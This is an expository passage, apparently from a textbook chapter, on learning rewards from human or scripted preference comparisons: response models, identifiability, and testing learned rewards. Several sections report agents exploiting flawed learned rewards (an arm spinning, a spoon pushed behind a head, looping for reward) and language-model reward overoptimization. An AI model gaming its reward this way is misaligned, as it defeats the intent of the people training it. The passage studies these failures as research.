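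Problems also arise when the judge and the network have different information. Wirth and colleagues point out that a reward for single steps assumes the judge's criterion depends only on the state and action, an assumption that can fail if the judge has more information about the state than the agent. For example, the judge may see in the video that someone is standing behind the robot, while the network receives only joint angles. If the judge disapproves for that reason, the network will learn to assign low reward to whatever the joints were doing.

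### Clips and instructions

The length of a clip limits which trade-offs the judge can see. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a problem like this one. A robot can leave a room in one step with a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if the reward for each of its steps is −4, and worse if it is −6. But a judge who compares single steps without error gives the same answers in both cases, because −4 and −6 are both better than −10. Two-step clips would distinguish these two cases, but the problem returns with a longer detour, and Knox and colleagues show how to construct such an example for any fixed clip length.

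The 1.5-second clips in the 2017 robot experiments covered 15 to 60 steps, depending on the task. They were long enough to show a stumble but not a slow loss of balance. Under the instructions, contractors were to judge only events they saw in the clip. The Atari contractors first had to play the game for five minutes. They also had to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, since the two clips usually started from different states.

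Some instructions were almost formulas. The instructions for one task, keeping the tip of a robot arm near a target, said that staying at an intermediate distance was better than being near for part of the clip and far for the rest. Suppose one arm spends half the clip on the target and half 2 cm away, while another stays 1 cm away throughout. Their average distance is the same, so a reward that matches this instruction needs a penalty that grows faster than the distance, such as the squared distance. The designers of the hydroelectric reward made the same kind of decision when they chose an exponent.

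In the driving game Enduro, the usual instruction was to pass as many cars as possible. A separate experiment used a different instruction, to avoid both passing other cars and being passed. After about 1,300 answers from the team, the agent learned to stay almost exactly level with other cars for much of the episode. The game and the training settings were the same, so the new behaviour came from the new instruction and the answers that followed it. In this case the method moved the specification into an instruction, which is much easier to write than a reward function for staying level with traffic.

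### Whose answers count

Instructions leave room for interpretation, so the choice of raters matters too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which raters interpreted the same written principles differently. In other studies it cites, people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore compare collecting preferences to designing a survey.

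Most methods pool everyone's answers and fit a single reward. Suppose 60% of the judges always prefer a fast robot and 40% always prefer a slow one. Their pooled answers are the same as those of one unsure person who picks the fast robot 60% of the time, so the learned reward doesn't record that the judges disagreed. The Bradley–Terry model gives the fast robot a reward that is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and a policy that maximises this reward is always fast. If the designer had hired enough people who preferred the slow robot to make them the majority, the policy would always be slow.

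The designer also decides how much each comparison counts. Wirth and colleagues found that all the methods in their survey gave every comparison the same weight. They suggest that comparisons involving dangerous behaviour might need more weight to prevent serious accidents. The designer would then have to decide how much more, which is close to choosing the size of a penalty.

### Episode endings, resets and discounting

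Suppose a task ends when the robot falls over, and the learned reward is +1 for every step, whatever the robot does. This reward contains no information about the task, but the robot will still learn to stay upright because falling stops the reward. If the reward is −1 for every step, the robot will learn to fall as soon as possible. Comparisons of equally long clips can't distinguish the two rewards, because they differ only by a constant. The fitting program's arbitrary choice of zero point may therefore determine whether the robot learns to stay upright or fall.

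Christiano and colleagues replaced such endings with a penalty in the robot tasks and also shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or when the game was over. The game still restarted, so to the agent, dying was a jump back to the beginning, which could even be useful. The scripted teacher therefore penalised the end of an episode in every game except Pong.

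An engineer who just wants a robot to walk has good reason to keep the original rules for ending an episode, since they provide useful guidance without any human answers. But those rules are then a hand-written part of the task, and their effect depends on whether the learned reward is positive or negative.

The judges also usually have no part in choosing the discount factor. Wirth and colleagues report that the methods in their survey weight every moment equally when they add up a trajectory's learned reward, so that the judge doesn't have to think about how rewards lose value over time. Christiano and colleagues did the same within each clip, but then trained the policies with a discount factor of 0.995 for the robots and 0.99 for the games. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or 2 a hundred steps later. With 0.99 the later reward is worth $2 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 0.73$, so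 the agent takes the reward now. With 0.995 it is worth about 1.21, so the agent waits. If the judges only compare single steps, the discount factor never enters the response model, and Knox and colleagues note that the judges' answers then can't determine it.

### Total reward and regret

The response model used so far mostly assumes that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where a segment starts and ends. In their response model, which contrastive preference learning later adopted, people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. If the environment has no randomness and there is no discounting, the regret of a segment from state $s_0$ to state $s_k$ is

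$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} R(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_k)\Big]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best total reward the agent can still collect from state $s$.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal ten steps away. One clip shows the robot taking three steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking three steps away.

| Clip | Total reward | Best value at start | Best value at end | Regret |
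|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps towards the goal | −3 | −10 | −7 | 0 |
| Three steps away from the goal | −3 | −10 | −13 | 6 |

The total rewards are equal, so the total-reward model predicts that people will prefer each robot with probability 50%. The regret model puts regret into the same formula, with a minus sign, and predicts a probability of $1/(1+e^{-6})$, or 99.8%, that people will prefer the robot that approaches the goal. The second prediction is closer to what most people would do.

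The formula subtracts the value of the first state, so it also corrects for the advantage of starting in a good state. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues suggested something similar as a possible way to compare trajectories that begin in different states.

When chance is involved, regret measures the quality of the decision rather than its outcome. Someone who judges by total reward prefers a clip of a person buying a winning lottery ticket to a clip of the person buying no ticket, but someone who judges by regret prefers the clip without the ticket, assuming that tickets are a bad bet.

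The disadvantage of the regret model is that the judge has to recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic when the judge has little expertise. People began comparing trajectories so they wouldn't have to predict what each action leads to, but the regret model assumes they make part of that prediction anyway.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step usually cost a dollar or two. People then compared pairs of short segments of play. The team discarded the answers of anyone who scored poorly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. This filter is reasonable for a game with known rules, but on a new task someone would have to decide in advance which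 preferences are mistakes.

The prediction error (average negative log-likelihood) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for coin flips. These errors are roughly equivalent to giving the observed answer a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, so regret predicted better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. More direct evidence is that, among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to prefer the segment with the larger improvement in the value of its state.

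The choice of model mattered less for the final policies. When the team trained on sets of about 180 or more answers, both models always led to near-optimal behaviour, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often. The team had also collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the total-reward model's results, and without that batch, the model did worse than random behaviour. The game had no chance events, so the data can't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes when luck makes a good decision turn out badly or a bad one turn out well.

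### When the program assumes the wrong model

Most systems assume total reward even though people's answers seem to fit regret better. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) investigates why these systems work anyway. If people answer by regret and the program assumes total reward, the program learns the optimal advantage, which is the negative of each step's regret. In the example above, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2.

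Used as a reward, this function has the same best policies as the true reward. The best action in every state gets 0 and every other action gets less, so the agent maximizes its total reward by taking the best action each time. The agent can also learn faster, because it gets immediate feedback on every step and doesn't have to discover the goal first. In tests on 100 small grid worlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from this function than from the true reward.

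The problem is again the zero point. Suppose the fitted reward function is too high by 1.5 everywhere. A step towards the goal then earns 1.5 and a step away loses only 0.5, so the robot can earn 1 each time it walks back and forth, and it never finishes. If the function is too low instead, an agent can end a task that it should continue.

Knox and colleagues reduced this error by including clips that continue past the end of an episode and fixing the reward at 0 for every step after the end. This brought the highest value in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

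They also compared using the learned function as a reward with simply taking the action it rates highest in each state, in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which use would do better from whether the agent could earn a positive total by looping and whether the right behaviour was to finish the episode. The wrong response model is therefore often harmless, but it can give the agent an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of an episode.

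The same confusion affects chatbot training. A conversation has many turns, but a rater usually compares single responses, and the usual training treats each response as if nothing came after it, which in effect sets the discount factor to zero. Knox and colleagues find no justification for this if the raters judge by immediate reward. If the raters judge by regret, they already take the rest of the conversation into account, so the discount factor doesn't matter.

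### Training people to fit the model

Designers can try to make people's answers fit the response model they already have instead of looking for a better one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game: displaying each segment's total reward or regret, training people to calculate it, and changing only the wording of the question. In every case, people learned the game's rewards first, and the aim was to change how they used those rewards in their answers.

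| Intervention | Intended model | People in the group | Answers fitted the model better | Learned reward was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Total reward | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training on the same game | Total reward | 10 | Yes | No |
| | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training on a different game | Total reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
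| Rewording the question | Total reward | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the number worked, but it is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate it would already have the reward. Training people also worked when they judged the same game afterwards. When they judged a different game, training them to use regret made no measurable difference to how well their answers fitted the regret model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game was too tiring. Untrained people's answers were also fairly close to the model already, which left less room for improvement.

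Rewording the question takes by far the least effort. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by total reward, the team asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage them to judge by regret, the team asked which path reflected better decision-making. Only the question about outcomes had a statistically significant effect, and it was small.

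In another version of the game, tunnels moved the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad result. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider what the vehicle had earned and where it had ended up. The question did not significantly increase agreement with the model based on those two factors, but it did make answers fit the regret model significantly better. A designer evidently can't tell how a wording will affect answers without testing it, and the researchers could run these tests only because they knew the reward that people were supposed to be using.

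### What no number of answers can settle

On a real task nobody knows the judge's reward, so the designer has to infer both the reward and the way the judge turns it into answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They model a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. For any observed behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

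Their proof covers behaviour in general, which includes answering queries. Suppose someone always chooses the clip with the faster robot. This person may like speed, may prefer slow robots and get every answer backwards, or may have no preference and choose the faster one out of habit. More answers of the same kind fit all three explanations equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help identify their preferences. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds little complexity to an explanation, so one in which the person gets everything backwards is about as simple as one in which they get everything right. Explanations in which the person has no real preferences can be simpler still, because they only have to describe the behaviour, not the reasons for it. Simplicity also depends on the language used to write the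 explanations, so the argument requires a reasonable choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the designer has to add assumptions about what people value or how they make mistakes, and that these assumptions can't come from observation.

A response model is such an assumption. The Bradley–Terry model rules out the backwards person because it assumes that people choose the better option more than half the time. Hardly anyone would object to that, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is irrational, which suggests that they share assumptions a designer could use. Choosing between two sensible explanations is harder. A person who dislikes every step equally and judges by regret gives the same answers with the same probabilities as a person who dislikes only steps away from the goal and judges by total reward. Knox and colleagues could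 compare the two response models only because they had taught people the rewards.

One reply is that this uncertainty may not matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the reply precise. Let $f(R)$ be all the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, even with unlimited questions, and let $g(R)$ be the thing the designer wants to calculate, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if

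$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions. In other words, the answers don't have to identify the reward, as long as every reward that fits them leads to the same policy.

Some uncertainty about the reward is harmless. Suppose a robot gets 5 extra points for entering a corridor and loses 5 for leaving it. Ignoring discounting, every complete run that starts and ends outside the corridor has the same total as before. Comparing these runs can't reveal the change, but the change doesn't affect the best policy either. This is an example of potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero wherever an episode ends. Potential shaping never changes which policies are best, in any environment.

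Whether the reply works also depends on the response model. Knox and colleagues call a response model identifiable if unlimited answers about every pair of segments would be enough to determine the best policies. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. Segments made up entirely of best actions have zero regret and all others have more, so we can tell which actions are best from the top-ranked segments.

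Total reward is not identifiable in general. Identifiability can fail when episodes vary in length, because of the unknown constant, and when segments are one step long, because of the unknown discount factor. It can also fail when the judge never makes mistakes. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one is equally likely to lose 10 or win some other amount. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases the judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so the answers are identical but the best policies differ.

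Even when the answers determine the best policy, they may do so only for the current environment. Suppose the robot from the earlier example, whose original reward is −1 per step, has a goal seven steps to the east. A learned reward that gives 0 for steps east and −2 for steps west has the same best policy as the original. If someone then opens a door to the west that makes the goal reachable in three steps, the robot should go west under the original reward, but under the learned reward it will keep going east. Skalse and colleagues point out a related problem with transitions that are currently impossible. The reward for these transitions can be anything without affecting the best policy, and no clip can show them. If a new gripper or a new room makes them possible, the learned reward for them is a guess.

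A reward learned from preferences can also fail when probabilities change, particularly if people judge by regret. Suppose a robot can either cross a wet floor, where it slips half the time, or wait, which has a reward of −1. One possible reward function gives 10 for a safe crossing and −10 for a slip, and another gives 0 for both. Crossing averages 0 under both functions, which is better than waiting, so a judge who considers only the quality of the decision gives the same answers under either. If the floor becomes so wet that the robot slips 90% of the time, crossing averages −8 under the first function, so the robot should wait, but the second still favours crossing.

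A judge who looked at outcomes would have revealed the difference by preferring a safe crossing to a slip. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore suggest collecting both kinds of answers, which together provide more information than either alone. In the lottery example, answers based on total reward show that winning is better than losing, and answers based on regret show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

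## Checking a reward learned from comparisons

Anyone who reads the formula for the hydroelectric reward can notice the mistake in its penalties, but a learned reward has no such formula. In one experiment below, the true reward was forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. The network that learned it has two hidden layers of 256 units, so the connections between those layers alone have 65,536 weights, and a person can't interpret any single weight. Designers have to test a learned reward to find its mistakes, and this testing is part of the work of using comparisons.

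The agent may also find the mistakes first, because it searches for whatever scores highest, including behaviour that no judge has seen. Suppose 1,000 kinds of unjudged behaviour are all worth 0, and the network's errors about them are random, with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the 1,000 errors is about 3.2 on average. With an error of that size, an agent that can produce all of these behaviours will choose the most overrated one over a good behaviour worth 3 that the network scores correctly.

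### Rewards that fit accidental features

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows how wrong a reward can be even when it predicts the judge's answers well. It uses three simulated tasks with known rewards: moving the tip of a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. To get varied trajectories, the researchers replaced some of a trained expert policy's actions with random ones. A scripted teacher then made 52,326 comparisons, the number of pairs among 324 trajectories. A person taking 3 to 5 seconds on each comparison would need 44 to 73 hours.

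The team tested each learned reward on 1,770 new comparisons and then trained a policy on that reward. The last two columns show the total learned reward for that policy and for a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned score of its own policy | Learned score of true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
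| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In every task, the learned reward scored the policy trained on it above the much more successful one. The fault was therefore in the reward, and training the policy longer would not have helped.

In nearly all the feeding trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. The signed difference is 10 for a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 for a spoon at the mouth, and −10 for a spoon 10 cm past it, so the last of these positions gets the highest reward. The two rules agree on almost all the training data, but the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

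The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. In the training data, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The spinning arm moved far faster than anything in the data, so even this small weight produced a large total reward.

Performance on the reaching task improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint speeds. This didn't help with feeding, because the misused input was the spoon's position, which the reward depends on. Scratching still failed with more data, a larger network and only relevant inputs. It improved only when the team added an input that records whether the robot has just scratched successfully, which is close to the hand-written reward that comparisons are supposed to replace.

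### When more training makes the agent worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used language models to make the first careful measurements of how true performance falls while the learned reward keeps rising. To avoid paying human judges, they treated a large scoring model's output as the true reward. They used this model to produce 100,000 comparisons and fitted other reward networks to most of them. They then optimised these learned rewards either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

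They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, using the same KL measure as in direct preference optimisation. The gain in true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Near the start, the gain from best-of-$n$ grows by about $\alpha$ per unit of distance. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

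Random errors alone don't easily explain the decline. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Then, on average, half of any gain in the learned reward is real, so the true reward keeps rising, but more slowly. A decline requires some other kind of error. The mistake about the spoon is a good candidate, because the learned reward there increases as the spoon moves farther past the mouth.

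A common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had the same effect as stopping early. It determined where on the curve training ended but didn't raise the curve, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty on robots, and performance got even worse. The designer still has to find the peak, and can't do so from the learned reward because it keeps rising past that point.

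Training the policy directly on preferences doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 are used in place of the true reward.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward, $\Delta$, in a simplified model:

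$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the largest permitted KL, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among responses, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The model assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so the comparisons give no information about responses that were not compared. At best, one can pick the highest-reward response among those $2pM$, and the best of $n$ draws from a bell curve grows only as $\sqrt{2\log n}$.

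Real reward networks generalise to new responses, but the formula still described them well. The team fitted networks to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a scoring model with 70 billion parameters, then used them to select among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true reward rose linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although for the smallest network $\log M$ fitted about equally well. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

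The amount of optimisation that the data can support also grows slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons adds about 0.7 to the useful KL, roughly enough to select among twice as many responses. Aouad and colleagues leave tests of the formula with human judges and with policies trained by reinforcement learning to future work. Their theory assumes that nobody chooses comparisons based on earlier answers, so comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour might do better.

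### Training a fresh agent on the finished reward

A learned reward can also fail even when the agent trained alongside it succeeded. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the finished reward and training a new agent on it from scratch.

Their main task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run forwards. The original agent went through 50 rounds of practice and queries. Across these rounds, a scripted teacher compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step segments, with the random errors of the Bradley–Terry model. The team varied only how long the agent practised between rounds, so its total practice ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount of practice, they learned ten rewards and trained five fresh agents on each reward, using the same algorithm and settings as for the original agents.

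More practice raised the original agents' true reward but lowered that of the fresh agents. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the mix of comparisons explains this. An agent that practises for longer between rounds soon runs well, so most of its 2,000 comparisons are between good segments. With 1 million steps, the comparisons covered the whole range from bad to good. A fresh agent starts by flailing, but the reward from the longer training run is based on very few comparisons of flailing. The original agent had got past that stage with the help of earlier versions of the reward.

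In another of their experiments, some fresh agents failed in a different way. The agent moves around a 20 by 20 grid, divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and earns reward for staying in the inner half. The original agents mostly stayed there, so few comparisons covered the outer half. When the reward was a single network, some fresh agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The network had accidentally given some outer cells very high rewards, which attracted the fresh agents.

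When the reward was the average of five networks, every fresh agent did at least as well as its original, though the original agents' performance hardly changed. If the networks' errors are independent, averaging five of them cuts the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2. Averaging probably wouldn't correct the mistake about the spoon, because networks trained on the same one-sided data would tend to make the same mistake.

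These results come from one simulated robot with a simple reward and from small grids. In a 10-by-10 grid, training the original agent for longer did no clear harm to the fresh agents. But McKinney and colleagues note that Ibarz and colleagues had already seen similar failures in Atari games.

A designer who needs only one policy for one environment can ignore these failures, since the policy works and the reward can be discarded. But they matter a great deal if someone wants to reuse the reward, for example to train a new policy for an arm with a heavier gripper. A good policy for the old gripper is no evidence that the reward will work for the new one. For reuse, it would be sensible to keep the early comparisons of clumsy behaviour and to allow for collecting new ones.

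Retraining is also a practical test because it needs no further comparisons, only computing time and someone to watch the new agent. A real robot, however, would have to repeat all its practice.

### Cheaper tests

The easiest test is to set aside some comparisons and measure how often the learned reward predicts them. This catches rewards that capture almost nothing about the preferences. Gao and colleagues, for example, found that networks fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted barely better than chance. High accuracy is weaker evidence of a reward's quality. In the robot experiments by Tien and colleagues, some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than rewards trained on less data that had 98.5% accuracy.

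Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024) prove in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough test error guarantees a good policy, but an error that looks low may not be low enough, because training the agent changes which situations it gets into. If a spinning arm appears in one test case in 10,000, a reward can be completely wrong about spinning and still be 99.99% accurate on the test.

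A better test is to compare the totals that the reward gives to behaviour that everyone agrees is good or bad. Comparing one successful feeding run with the trained robot's attempt could have exposed the reward that gave a higher score to a spoon behind the head. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, recommend this test for both learned and hand-written rewards. They applied it to nine hand-written rewards from published research on self-driving cars, comparing a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher total.

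The same totals show how much risk a reward makes worthwhile. Suppose arriving after a 10 km trip earns 100, crashing halfway earns −50 and staying parked earns 0. One arrival then makes up for two crashes, so driving scores better than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 10 km. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for the nine published rewards, one of which was for a racing game. Even under the strictest, driving would score better than staying parked at up to 2,000 times the crash rate they estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17.

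Someone has to think of the right bad behaviour to test in advance. A crash is an obvious choice, but hardly anyone would think of testing a spinning arm. Continued labelling avoids this problem because the agent produces the bad behaviour for the judge to reject.

But the agent can get worse if the questions stop too early. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022), one person taught a simulated spacecraft to land using about 600 comparisons. In one run, the person answered them all during the first 100 episodes. The agent then kept training on the fixed reward and gradually got worse, because the reward was high near the ground at any speed and the craft came down too fast. In another run, the person spread the same number of answers over more of the training. The final reward penalised a fast descent, and the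 craft landed softly. This compares only one run of each kind, but a maze task produced the same pattern.

Even so, labelling throughout training mainly protects the agent being trained. The teacher in the HalfCheetah experiments also answered queries in every round, and new agents trained on the learned reward still failed.

### Rewards that people can read

The landing reward was easy to diagnose because Bewley and Lecue had made it readable. It is a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 1.16. The answers lead to one of a small number of boxes, each with a single reward value.

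To fill in the boxes, the program first uses the comparisons to estimate a total score for each trajectory. It spreads that score evenly over the trajectory's steps and gives each box the average of the steps that fall inside it. Suppose one 200-step trajectory scores 100 and another scores −100, which gives 0.5 and −0.5 per step. If the better one spends 30 steps in a box and the worse one 10, the reward for that box is (30 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5)/40 = 0.25. The program adds questions that make the steps within each box more alike, then removes those that don't help enough to predict the judge's answers.

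In one test, 62 people compared recordings from four simulated tasks, giving about 600 answers per task. Agents trained on these answers balanced a pendulum and landed a spacecraft nearly as well as agents trained on a scripted teacher's answers. The gap was larger in a maze and in a task where a car drives to a goal. The car sometimes drove straight ahead even though the goal was behind it.

The car's tree had only eight boxes, and the mistake was visible in it. It sensibly gave the car 0.61 per step for being within 1.16 of the goal. But far from the goal, it took away about 0.5 per step for leaving a narrow corridor around the car's starting line. Inside the corridor, it gave 0.15 to 0.25 for facing away from the goal and slightly less than zero for facing it. Bewley and Lecue traced the corridor to the recordings, in which the car always started out facing right, so the runs that reached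 the goal were mostly those with the goal straight ahead. Like the spinning arm's speed, this is an accidental feature, but here a designer can find it by reading the tree and correct it by starting the car in different directions.

In a later comparison with neural networks, the readability of trees came with some loss of performance. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, trained simulated aircraft on 1,000 scripted comparisons per task. They measured the loss in performance relative to training on the true reward, on a scale where a random policy loses 100%. In a formation-flying task, the median loss was 12% with a tree and zero with a network. In a landing task, it was 5% with a tree and 1.4% with a network. Each question in these trees was selected by how many of the teacher's answers the tree would then predict correctly. With the original rule for selecting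 questions, the loss in formation flying was 28%.

A loss of 5% would be acceptable for many purposes. One tree for the task of chasing another aircraft had 17 boxes and included the correct minimum altitude of 50. It also revealed a gap in the learned reward, because the ideal distance from the other aircraft was 20 but the tree did not test for any distance below 43.3. A designer who sees this gap knows which comparisons to request next.

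The tree's questions are readable, though, only because their inputs are quantities such as altitude and distance. A designer would learn very little from a question about the brightness of one pixel in a camera image, so the designer usually still has to choose features for a tree.

### Mistakes in hand-written rewards

Comparing learned rewards with error-free hand-written rewards would be unfair. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The team then watched 30 people with training or research experience in the field write a reward for a very small task.

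The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its task is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. The participants specified the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They had an hour and could train agents to test their choices, but 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts.

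One participant gave a reward of −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants reasoned by rating how good each situation was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Regan and Boutilier had warned about this kind of confusion between reward and value.

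Hand-written rewards can also fail when someone reuses them. The team trained agents on 5,196 versions of the four numbers and ranked the versions by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.07, where 1 means identical rankings). In the study with participants, 15 of the 22 people the team could assess had rejected a reward that, with at least one standard algorithm, worked much better than their final choice. In one case the rejected reward scored 138,092 and the final one 1,031.

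Booth and colleagues didn't ask the same people to teach the task by comparisons, so these figures can't show which method leads to more mistakes. They do show that even people who know the field are prone to mistakes when writing just four numbers. The remaining advantage of a hand-written reward is that its mistakes are easier to find. Someone who looks at the four numbers above may notice that an agent can collect 0.3 a step without ever eating. In the network that rewarded spinning, the mistake was a slightly higher reward for fast-moving joints, spread over thousands of weights.

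## Letting a program or a language model state the preferences

When a program or a language model answers the queries, someone has to write the preference function as code, a formal rule or a prompt. The objection that a preference function is no easier to write than a reward function then applies, because the main reply to it was that a person can compare two clips without writing down a rule. The scripted teachers in benchmarks avoid the problem by using an existing reward function. A new task has no such function, so writing a preference function helps only if it is shorter than the reward function it would replace, or at least harder to get wrong.

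### Writing the task as an automaton

Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, write the task as an automaton, a diagram of stages with rules for moving from one to the next. In one of their tasks, an agent on a 7-by-7 grid has to defeat a dragon. It needs a shield and a sword, and the sword is in a chest that opens only with a key. A reward that depends only on the agent's position can't express this, because reaching the dragon is useless without the sword and shield. The automaton keeps track of what the agent has already collected. Training works as follows:

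1. The agent produces trajectories.
2. A hand-written labelling function lists the relevant facts about each state, such as whether the agent has the key. The automaton changes stage when the facts match one of its rules.
3. The program gives each trajectory $\tau$ the score $w_s N_s(\tau) - w_d\, d(\tau)$. Here $N_s$ is the number of subgoals completed in the right order, $d$ is the distance from the agent's last position to the next subgoal, and $w_s$ and $w_d$ are weights.
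4. In each pair of trajectories, the program prefers the one with the higher score.
5. It fits a reward function that puts the total for each preferred trajectory above the other's by at least a fixed margin. The automaton's current stage is one of the inputs to this reward.
6. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the learned reward. The static version does this once, with comparisons of random behaviour, while the dynamic version keeps comparing new trajectories.

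The score is a hand-written number, but the program uses it only to rank trajectories, which makes the weights easier to choose. Squares on the grid are at most 12 steps apart, so with $w_d = 1$, every $w_s$ above 12 produces the same ranking. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide whether the sword is worth 20 points or 200, a decision that a reward machine (an automaton with a reward attached to each change of stage) would require.

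When actions have uncertain results, someone again has to decide which risks are worth taking, because a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine that, as in the cancer task. If a shortcut to the sword has a 10% risk of ending in a pit, the learned reward will determine whether the agent takes it, even though nobody chose how much risk to accept. Alinejad and colleagues prove that their method finds a nearly optimal policy in finite problems, but they assume that the learned return is close to the true return for most trajectories, which rankings alone can't guarantee.

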